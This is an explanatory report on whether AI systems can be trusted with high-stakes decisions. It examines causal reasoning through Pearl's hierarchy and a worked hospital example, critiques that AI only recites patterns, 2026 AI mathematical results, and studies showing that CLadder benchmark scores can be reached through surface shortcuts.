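# Can current AI systems be trusted with high-stakes decisions? The evidence on causal reasoning, social judgement and strategy

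## What does it mean to hand a high-stakes decision to an AI system?

A high-stakes decision is one where a mistake can do severe harm or be hard to reverse, such as which drug a patient gets, whom a court releases or whether an army fires. Handing such a decision to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means letting the system's choice take effect without a person approving it first. People disagree about whether today's systems are fit for this. Critics claim that machine learning, a set of methods by which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, produces systems that are weak at reasoning about causes, judging people and social situations, and outwitting competitors. Defenders point to test scores, which have risen fast.

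People already use AI systems for a good deal of serious work. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations that users held with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the spring of 2026. Among conversations with a task to assess, 12% were high-stakes by their measure, and another 44% affected outsiders, were difficult to undo or carried a high internal cost. In legal and financial guidance, the high-stakes share was about 24%. These shares are rough, because a language model classified the conversations using instructions that the researchers had tuned on only ten hand-labelled conversations per measure. Most of the conversations also fell short of delegation, since the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. The sample excluded the products in which Claude works through long tasks by itself.

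### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision depend as much on whether it can be reversed as on how severe its consequences could be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) counts making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, but drafting the same email as reversible. The email example shows that an action can be irreversible even when its consequences are minor.

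Users seem to feel this difference. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose AI agent. The task the researchers framed as highest-stakes scored much like the low-stakes tasks. Participants withdrew trust and wanted to confirm the action in a different task, plausibly because its effects were visible to outsiders and hard to undo. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered.

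People pay too little attention to how soon errors show. A wrong dose of a blood thinner may show within days and a bad hire within a year. The mistake of rejecting a good applicant may never show, because nobody sees how that person would have done the job. A system that decides thousands of cases repeats its mistake until someone notices, so a decision whose errors do moderate harm but show slowly can be worse to delegate than one whose errors do more harm but show quickly. Tomašev and colleagues list a related property, verifiability, which is how difficult and costly it is to check an outcome. They argue that when checking is difficult, the choice is between a highly trusted delegate and expensive human oversight.

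### Advice, approval and action alone

Suppose a patient asks to renew a prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Since the last visit, the patient has started taking potassium supplements, which can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels when taken with lisinopril.

If the system only advises, it reads the record and lists its concerns, and the doctor decides and writes the prescription. If the system misses the supplements, a doctor who reads the record still has an independent chance to catch them.

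If the system acts after approval, it prepares the renewal and the doctor clicks to release it. The doctor can still refuse, but the work has changed from forming a judgement to looking for a reason to object, perhaps for the fortieth time that afternoon. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) warns of "meaningless rubber stamping" here. A doctor who approves without thinking has in effect delegated the decision to the system. The paper also notes that an agent that seeks approval only for consequential actions must first work out which actions are consequential.

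If the system acts alone, the order goes straight to the pharmacy, and the doctor learns of any mistake from a later spot check or from the hospital. Only this arrangement is delegation in the strict sense. Utah is testing a staged move towards it for prescription renewals, which the law firm Dinsmore describes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The people who build and deploy the system choose which arrangement applies. Feng and colleagues, who divide the range more finely into five levels, stress that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. Adding a human check does not always make the system safer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intervention may make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

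### The kinds of system

Arguments about "AI" in this area often slide between three quite different things, and evidence about one rarely carries over to another.

A predictive model gives each case a score, such as the chance that a borrower will repay or that a patient will return to hospital. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model also learns any patterns that past human decisions left in the data. Bhardwaj's *The limits of AI* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from a male-dominated company's old résumés and ends up treating being male as a qualification, even though no résumé mentions gender.

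Game-playing programs learn one game. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Both began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against versions of themselves, with training favouring the choices that led to wins. In 2023 the policy institute Chatham House objected that such victories do not prove that AI will succeed in the physical world or in safety-critical settings. That is plainly right for these programs, since AlphaGo can only play Go.

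Language models are the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in their training. In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and other material, and learns to predict what comes next in the text. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, using human ratings or, for subjects like mathematics and programming, automatic checks that the answer is correct. A language model agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, that let it take actions over many steps. Most of the current dispute concerns these agents, because the same agent can draft a diagnosis and negotiate a contract.

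### What a test score measures

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Treating a score on these problems as a measure of mathematical reasoning is an inference that needs justification. Of the 445 language model benchmarks reviewed in the paper, only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

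A score of 85% means little without a human baseline, which is the score of people who took the same test under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education gets the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Common practice is looser. Bean and colleagues found a human comparison in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found a baseline in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Even a careful baseline can involve the wrong people for a decision about delegation. For example, a system that writes prescriptions should be compared with the doctors who would otherwise write them.

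Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions, or of patterns that give away their answers, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key, so that their marks alone can't distinguish them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem text for some of the benchmark's programming tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them, so some correct answers were probably marked as failures.

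Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which answers reach a model, and keeping the test questions secret closes only one. The questions may come from published sources that the model has already processed, or concern events that took place before its training ended. An agent with web access may look up the answers during the test. A new question can also follow an old template, in which case the model can succeed by recognising the template, without the reasoning that the test is supposed to require.

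### The three alleged gaps

The prescription shows why a decision-maker would need each of the disputed abilities.

Whoever makes a decision has to know what acting on it will change. Hospital records may show that patients on a stronger drug die more often, but only because doctors gave it to the sickest patients. An AI system that concludes the drug is causing the deaths will withhold it from the people who need it most. Critics, including the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, doubt that a system can gain the causal knowledge to avoid this mistake by learning from past data.

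The action also has to work for the people involved. A correct prescription doesn't help if the patient doesn't follow it, and a good doctor notices when a patient hasn't understood the instructions or is too embarrassed to mention the price. Critics allege that AI systems misjudge the person they are dealing with, despite having processed a great deal of writing about people.

Sometimes another party is trying to defeat the decision-maker. Someone who wants pills to resell will change their story to fit whatever the system checks for. Companies and armies face opponents who adapt in the same way on a larger scale, and a decision-maker who cannot foresee their responses will choose moves that look good at first but fail once the opponent responds. Sceptics question whether skill at games with fixed rules helps much when opponents can change the rules.

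Other objections would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Chatham House held that AI systems can never be "held accountable" in the sense that applies to humans, and many people believe that a patient or a defendant has a right to a human decision. These may be good reasons not to delegate, but they are separate from the question of competence, so no benchmark result could resolve them.

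### Claims of principle, performance and reliability

Each alleged gap comes in three versions, which people on both sides tend to run together.

- A claim of principle holds that systems of this kind can never have the ability. Bhardwaj makes one in writing that AI can mimic the forming of creative, plausible guesses but cannot genuinely do it, and that it cannot truly reason through causal links.
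- A claim of performance holds that today's systems score too low on the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics and science problems that need novel insight among the tasks that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do.
- A claim of reliability holds that today's systems have the ability but do not show it consistently enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made such a claim about fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

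A high score on a sound test refutes the claim that AI systems can't perform the task it measures, so such claims can become outdated quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) opens with AI-assisted, machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That work is hard to reconcile with a general inability to solve problems that need new ideas.

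The same score does not refute a claim of principle, because its defender can reply that the system has only reproduced patterns. Sometimes that reply is correct. Angulo and colleagues note that models with high scores on newly written word problems often fail once someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They suggest fixing a set of such changes before the test and reporting the score with and without them. If the score holds up, the reply is much weaker. A critic can still insist that all of it is mimicry, but this matters for delegation only if mimicry would sometimes lead to different decisions from the real thing. Bhardwaj points to such a difference in "edge cases" that the training data did not contain, and that part of the claim can be tested.

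Reliability depends on how errors are distributed, which an average doesn't show. Kelly and colleagues, a team at Google, wrote 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each to pass a family, the average fell to 85.8%. These figures overstate everyday failure, since the team kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family.

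If a model with 97% accuracy erred independently on each try, it would be right sixteen times in a row about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did much better than that, so their errors were concentrated on particular questions. The same distinction matters for a prescribing system with 97% accuracy. If it erred on a random 3% of requests, running it twice and comparing the answers would expose most of its mistakes. If it always gave the same wrong answer for the same 3% of patients, perhaps those who take a certain supplement, running it again would not expose the mistakes.

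## Why might a system trained on data fail to understand causes?

A prescribing system that is wrong about the same patients every time may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real pattern in its records. The reason is often a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, here are invented records for 200 patients at a hospital where doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill.

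| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 58% against 72%, yet the treated do better by ten percentage points among both severe and mild patients. Their overall rate is lower because severe patients recover less often, and four-fifths of the treated patients were severe, against one-fifth of the untreated. The 58% figure is the right prediction for a treated patient about whom nothing else is known, but it doesn't show whether the drug helps.

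### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what to expect after observing something. The 58% is an answer at this level. It is written P(Y | X), the probability of recovery Y among patients who happened to get treatment X.

The second level is intervention. The notation do(X) means setting X from outside, as opposed to observing that X occurred, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of recovery if the hospital gave everyone the drug. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the general rule for calculating it. The first step is to write the probability of every combination as a product in which each variable depends only on its direct causes. Here severity Z influences treatment, and both influence recovery:

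P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

The middle factor describes the doctors' habit of treating the severely ill. If the hospital treats everyone, that habit no longer matters, so the factor drops out. Adding up over the levels of severity gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Half the patients are severe and half are mild. If everyone gets the drug, recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70%. If nobody gets it, recovery is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so the drug raises recovery by ten percentage points. The misleading 58% uses the same recovery rates for treated patients but weights them by the mix of patients the doctors chose to treat, which was 80% severe and 20% mild (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2).

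The third level is the counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered. Would that patient have recovered without it? Answering this requires a structural causal model. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) defines such a model as a set of observed variables, unobserved background variables with their probabilities, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables.

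Even a perfect trial may not show whether a patient who recovered on a drug would have recovered without it. In one possible group of 100 severe patients, 40 would recover with or without the drug, 10 only with it, and 50 not at all. In another, 50 would recover only with the drug, 40 only without it, and 10 not at all. A perfect trial would give the same recovery rates for both groups, 50% with treatment and 40% without. But a treated patient who recovered would have had an 80% chance of recovering anyway in the first group and no chance in the second. A court faces this kind of question when it has to decide whether a doctor's choice harmed a particular patient.

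As Ibeling and Icard (2021) set out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, a full set of answers at a higher level determines the answers at lower levels. The reverse does not hold, which is a problem for a system that learns from records.

### What records cannot settle

The adjustment relied on the assumption that severity came first and influenced who got the drug, but nothing in the table supports this. Suppose instead that doctors assigned the drug by coin toss, staff recorded severity a week later, and the drug itself makes some patients severely ill. The table could look exactly the same, but severity would now be an effect of the drug. Adjusting for it would hide the harm, and the raw comparison, in which the drug lowers recovery from 72% to 58%, would be correct. Two hospitals, one in each situation, could therefore have identical records but should make opposite decisions.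 A million more records of the same kind would not help either hospital choose.

Researchers call a causal effect identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions are enough to compute it. In the example, the effect is identifiable under either assumption about severity, but not without one.

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard generalised this in 2022 as the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt summarise it, complete knowledge at the level of association is almost always insufficient to answer all questions at the level of intervention. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero among possible causal models, so a model picked at random would have zero probability of being one. Because the theorem is about answering all such questions, some effects may still be identifiable, and adding assumptions makes more of them identifiable.

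The theorem limits what anyone can learn from observation alone, people included. It counts against language models in particular only if text contains nothing but associations. That is true in the sense that a model in pre-training processes text and changes nothing in the world, but some of that text reports randomised trials, which record what happened after somebody set X from outside. A model trained on such reports gets the results of interventions second-hand, as most doctors do. Textbooks also supply causal assumptions, for instance that doctors prescribe stronger drugs to sicker patients.

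So the theorem doesn't show that a model trained on text must lack causal knowledge. It does apply when someone gives a model only a table of hospital records and asks whether a drug works. No system, however capable, can work out the answer from the table alone. A confident answer would have to rest on assumptions from elsewhere, and whoever acts on it needs to know what those assumptions were.

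### Causal parrots

If causal knowledge is already in the training text, a language model may only be repeating it. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) build an argument on this possibility in *Causal Parrots*. They define a "meta SCM", a structural causal model (SCM) whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs. An ordinary SCM of smoking would have variables for smoking and cancer. In a meta SCM, the fact that smoking causes cancer would itself be the value of a variable, and would influence what people write. A language model could learn the resulting correlations between sentences and correctly state that smoking causes cancer without any model of smoking or cancer.

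Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be causal" in principle. They suggest that the models sometimes succeed by reciting causal facts from their training data, but they label this a conjecture. Even if recitation could explain a correct answer, the model may have done more than recite. Their experiments found that the models were weak even at reciting, but those results measured performance in 2023 and have little bearing on current models.

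If a system only recites, it should do well on causal facts that appear in print and badly on questions that require combining facts in a new way. Benchmarks such as CLadder try to test the latter by requiring a calculation.

A system that only recites what it has read could catch the dangerous mix of lisinopril and potassium supplements, which is in any standard drug reference. It would need more than that to handle a patient whose combination of illnesses nobody has written about, or a hospital whose records are unusual in some way, such as severity scores that staff enter late.

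### The argument from early flight

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that a language model can only restate what people have already said, because it predicts the next word from patterns in trillions of words of past writing. On this account, its output is right only where true claims outnumber false ones in that writing. They imagine a model trained on everything written up to 1633. If asked about Galileo's view that the earth moves around the sun, it would give the answer found in Aristotle, Ptolemy and the great majority of texts, that the sun moves around the earth.

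People, by contrast, can believe something the evidence does not yet support. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry and consider it essential to new knowledge. The belief leads a person to form a theory of what would cause the desired result, which they can use to identify experiments that could produce the missing evidence.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines were impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and in 1903 Samuel Langley's attempts failed in front of large audiences. Anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have thought powered flight unlikely, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

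Like LeConte, the Wright brothers studied birds, but they focused on how birds position their wings in a turn rather than on how much they weigh. They asked why earlier machines had failed and divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of many shapes, sizes and angles. Their measurements showed that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift.

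In terms of Pearl's levels, LeConte's mistake was to treat an association between weight and flight in birds as a limit on what would happen if someone built a heavy machine with an engine. The Wrights set the shape of the wing themselves and measured the result. This is a good argument that some decisions need experiments, but a much weaker argument that people and machines differ, because LeConte and Kelvin were people and made exactly the mistake that the paper attributes to AI.

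The example also has a selection problem, which Felin and Holweg partly concede. They say they chose it opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. Lilienthal also believed in human flight. Someone deciding whether to delegate a decision would want to know how often people who defy the evidence turn out to be right, which can't be worked out from one famous success.

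*Theory-Based Decisions*, an overview of the school of management research behind the argument, offers more systematic evidence. It cites randomised trials, several of them large replications, as strong support for teaching decision-makers to work like scientists. It also extends Pearl's approach from explaining past events, such as whether smoking causes cancer, to working out which actions would bring about a desired future. A company considering an acquisition, for example, should check how similar deals performed, but also set out why this one would create value and test the steps in that reasoning. This seems sensible, but the trials measure how the teaching affects people and don't compare people with AI. And if tools and training can teach people to theorise, it is harder to see why a machine could never follow the same method.

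Felin and Holweg's account of how language models work also leaves out post-training, which can reward a correct answer in mathematics or programming however rare that answer is in past writing. They support their view with evidence that models do badly when someone slightly rewords a familiar puzzle. This is a real weakness, but poor performance doesn't establish an inherent limit. They write in the main text that a language model "inherently" cannot go beyond its inputs, but allow in a footnote that future systems might replicate the human reasoning they describe. If so, their claim is about the systems of early 2024, and results from newer systems can refute it.

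### Learning to experiment

*A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"* (Hunter, 2024) raises two objections to an early draft of that paper. The first is that a language model can take a contrarian position if its instructions call for one. Claude 3 Sonnet said no when asked plainly whether a table is conscious, but when told to act as a creative scientist who develops theories for unexpected phenomena, it speculated that tables might have some rudimentary awareness.

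This shows that a model can depart from the majority view, but little more. It is easy to produce an unlikely claim on request. The Wrights' achievement was to choose one worth years of work and find out how to test it.

Hunter's second objection is better. To learn whether hot surfaces cause pain, someone has to change a surface's temperature and observe the result. An experiment is therefore a sequence of actions, just as a text is a sequence of words. If a model can learn to predict a suitable next word, it could learn to predict a suitable next action, and so carry out the experiments that turn a guess into a theory. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that cannot act on its environment cannot gain new knowledge of it, but attributes this limit to the inability to act, not to learning by prediction.

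In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert that experimented first and then used what it had found. When the agents could act for themselves, they experimented too, and discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. A system can therefore learn how to experiment from a passive record of someone else's experiments. However, these environments were simple and artificial, and the agents could change every variable, which an agent in a hospital could not do.

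Language model agents can already experiment easily when they debug programs. An agent can change one line, run the program again and see whether the error disappears. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and the agent can repeat it a hundred times in an afternoon. A prescribing agent cannot withhold a drug from random patients to see who gets worse, and a bank's agent cannot easily lend to people it expects to default. Human doctors and bankers work under the same restrictions, but they can ask colleagues and read about other people's trials. A model with good access to the research literature can read about those trials too.

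### What adapting to change requires

Suppose a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that the doctor's previous patients had not. A good doctor can adjust at once, without making random decisions to see how they turn out. Richens and Everitt use this example to illustrate a theorem about what this adjustment requires.

In the theorem's set-up, an agent makes a decision from partial information and gets a score. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. The environment is then changed by intervening on its variables, possibly at random. The agent knows what kind of change has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem shows that, for almost all environments, if an agent's regret stays low under every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that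 influences the score. The model is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In a simple version based on the hospital example, an agent predicts whether a patient will recover and scores a point if it is right. An examiner who does not know the drug's effect tells the agent that the patient will get the drug with probability p, and that otherwise something will make recovery impossible. The true chance of recovery is 0.7p, so an ideal agent starts predicting recovery when p passes 0.714, where that chance reaches one half. The examiner sees the switch and divides 0.5 by 0.714 to get 0.7, which is P(Y | do(X)). If the examiner repeats the procedure with the drug withheld, the agent switches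 at p = 0.833, and the same calculation gives 0.6.

An agent that relied on the misleading 58% would not switch until p = 0.862. For p between 0.714 and 0.862, it would make the wrong prediction and lose points. To do well under all of these changes, an agent has to act as if it knew the drug's real effect.

Richens and Everitt support one part of the critics' case, that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with change. A system that has learned only correlations will fail under some changes. But their theorem applies to any agent, whatever its design or training, so it gives no reason to think that systems trained on data cannot acquire causal knowledge.

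Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to an agent that adapts well to interventions on every variable that matters, including those it cannot observe. It does not show that any current AI system has learned a causal model, and a benchmark tests only the changes its designers thought of. The proof is also limited to tasks in which the decision does not change the situation, such as predicting an outcome or classifying an image. Prescribing a drug changes the patient, and Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but did not prove it. They add that no agent can learn a causal model that cannot be identified from its training data, and they leave open whether current training methods are sufficient.

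In one encouraging experiment, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. The model had learned more than surface correlations by predicting sequences, though only in a game with 64 squares and fixed rules.

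The theorem is easier to use for finding gaps in a system's causal knowledge than for certifying that there are none. A hospital could tell a system that every patient on a ward has started a particular drug and check whether its risk estimates change by the right amount. If they don't, the system lacks some of the causal knowledge it needs, but passing the test rules out only one gap.

### New theorems as a test of novelty

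Felin and Holweg also claim that language models cannot generate new knowledge, apart from random flukes. The mathematical results of 2026 refute this. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. This was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, so the training data did not contain the answer.

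A single result achieved with a human expert might leave doubt about who contributed what, but hundreds of results leave less. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions its model had found when given about 4,000 major open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many candidates, and most of the rest were general proofs. Of the 372, 42% had a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs, but too many remain for them to be flukes.

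A defender of the original claim could say, with some justification, that the model only recombined what mathematicians had already written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in the solutions to two of the problems. He also called those solutions "deeply creative" and said that the two problems could hardly be further apart.

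Human mathematicians also recombine old ideas, and the hard part is picking a useful combination out of countless useless ones. *Theory-Based Decisions* makes the same point about new technology and credits human theorising with the ability to pick, but in these cases the model picked the useful combination. People have also built on what AI found. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. If recombination can produce these results, describing a model's work as recombination no longer identifies an important limit.

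The October results do not refute a narrower version of the claim. Felin and Holweg rank the ability to formulate a problem above the ability to solve one. The model was given a list of problems, so the results cannot show whether it could have identified which questions were worth asking.

They are also weaker evidence about causes in the world. A proof starts from stated assumptions, and everything needed to judge it is on the page. A causal claim about a drug depends on facts that may be missing from the records, as in the example of the two hospitals. Two contradictory claims can fit the same records equally well, and more reasoning about those records will not show which is right.

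Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced no result for more than 3,600 of the problems, which wasted little besides computing time. When a system prescribes drugs, there may be no checker to discard bad prescriptions before they reach a patient. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of even the successful October results, although he expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas.

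Mathematical skill carries over to part of the work. Once someone has stated that severity influenced the choice of treatment, deriving the adjustment formula takes only a little algebra, which should be easy for a system that can prove major theorems. But to find out whether the staff recorded severity before the treatment or a week after it, the system would have to check the dates in the records or ask a nurse.

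## Do high scores on causal reasoning tests show causal reasoning?

CLadder, a widely used test of formal causal reasoning in language models, measures whether a model can calculate an answer from given facts, but not whether it can find those facts. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released it in 2023 as a program that generates questions. The program picks a causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect) and adds probabilities and a short story. It then writes a yes-or-no question and computes the answer.

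Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, give an example of this kind of question. In an imaginary world, a husband influences his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also influences the clock. The husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. It rings 76% of the time if he sets it and 26% of the time if he doesn't. Is the alarm more likely to ring than to stay silent? The solution weights each ringing rate by how often it applies:

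0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.645

This is more than one half, so the answer is yes.

That question belongs to the lowest of Pearl's levels, association. CLadder has ten types of question, covering all three levels. One type asks whether setting one variable would raise the chance of another. Another asks whether to compare cases overall or group by group, which was the problem with the hospital records. A third, the deterministic counterfactual, asks whether something would still have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. Every question supplies the graph and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls this a closed setting. CLadder therefore can't show whether a model would notice that a hospital had failed to record a confounder.

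Scores have risen well above the 50% expected from guessing. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, cite 64% for GPT-4 in the original 2023 study. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested old and new models on 9,866 freshly generated questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 94.7% when it could work through intermediate steps before answering.

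### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues don't think these scores show causal reasoning, because they found that the question generator leaves patterns in the questions that reveal the answers.

Many CLadder questions about the effect of a treatment state the chance of the outcome without the treatment and then with it. A solver who compares those two numbers, and checks whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", will be right almost every time. Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but the other five make almost no difference to the answer. In the hospital records, the same comparison (58% against 72%) gave the wrong answer. A good test of causal reasoning needs plenty of cases like that, and CLadder evidently has few.

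The pattern is even simpler in questions about collider bias, a misleading association between two causes that share an effect. If a hospital admits people for either a broken leg or pneumonia, patients without one will usually have the other, even though neither condition affects the other. In CLadder, the answer to these questions is always no if the question asks whether X affects Y, and always yes if it asks whether X does *not* affect Y, whatever numbers the question gives.

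To measure how many questions such patterns could answer, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained phrases like "more likely". Although it never received the causal graph, it answered 87% of unseen questions correctly, more than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning.

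Language models can learn the patterns as well. Four open models that had probably not encountered CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they all scored above 94%. Commercial models may also have been trained on CLadder questions, since copies have been online since 2023. Clarke and colleagues cite another team that saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style text without being asked. Testing models on newly generated questions doesn't solve this problem, because the new questions contain the same patterns.

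The researchers then deleted parts of the questions. Each question opens with background conditions and a statement of what causes what, which a formal causal solution normally needs. Removing all of this lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities should have reduced the models to guessing, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

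Small changes of wording sometimes had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", it got the question wrong almost every time. It answered a nearly identical question, with different variable names, correctly only 8% of the time even with its original wording.

### What the shortcuts leave open

This is strong evidence against the test. A program with no knowledge of causes can reach 87%, so a score near that doesn't show causal reasoning, and even a higher score is weak evidence if the model has trained on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that the best models most likely succeed by exploiting these patterns, though their own results give some reason to doubt this.

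The table shows some of their scores in percent. The last column is for a different test, CounterBench. The newest GPT model they tested was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Solver | CLadder, all types | Deterministic counterfactuals | Collider bias | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
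| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 70.1 | 56.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 | 52.1 |

On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%, so the forest's shortcuts don't explain GPT-5.5's score. A second forest, which used a numerical summary of the whole question text, also scored near chance (51.7%). There may be subtler patterns that only a language model can pick up, but nobody has shown what they are.

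The collider questions are also evidence against the idea that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds on other questions by remembering how CLadder's generator works. They have the easiest shortcut in the test, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of them right. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 69.7%. That score doesn't reflect well on the model's causal reasoning either, because correct reasoning leads to the same answers as the shortcut.

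Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. If the two settings use the same trained model, as their names suggest, its training data included the same amount of CLadder in both, so exposure alone can't explain the gain. Reasoning might still help a model apply a shortcut it has already learned.

A more benign explanation also accounts for at least part of the deletion results. The solution to the alarm question never uses the statement of what causes what, and 1,200 of the 9,866 questions are of that type. In others, a reader can guess the missing causes from the story. For example, most people could work out that setting an alarm makes it ring. The generator also tends to give the effects in each story a fixed direction, so a sensible guess can beat chance even after the numbers are removed.

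So the study shows that a high CLadder score doesn't prove causal reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the models lack the ability. It gives even less support to the claim that systems trained on text must be causal parrots. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping future generators secret, or at least comparing every language model with a simple program trained on the same public data. That comparison would take very little effort, and anyone quoting a benchmark score as a reason to delegate should ask for it.

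### Two results for one model

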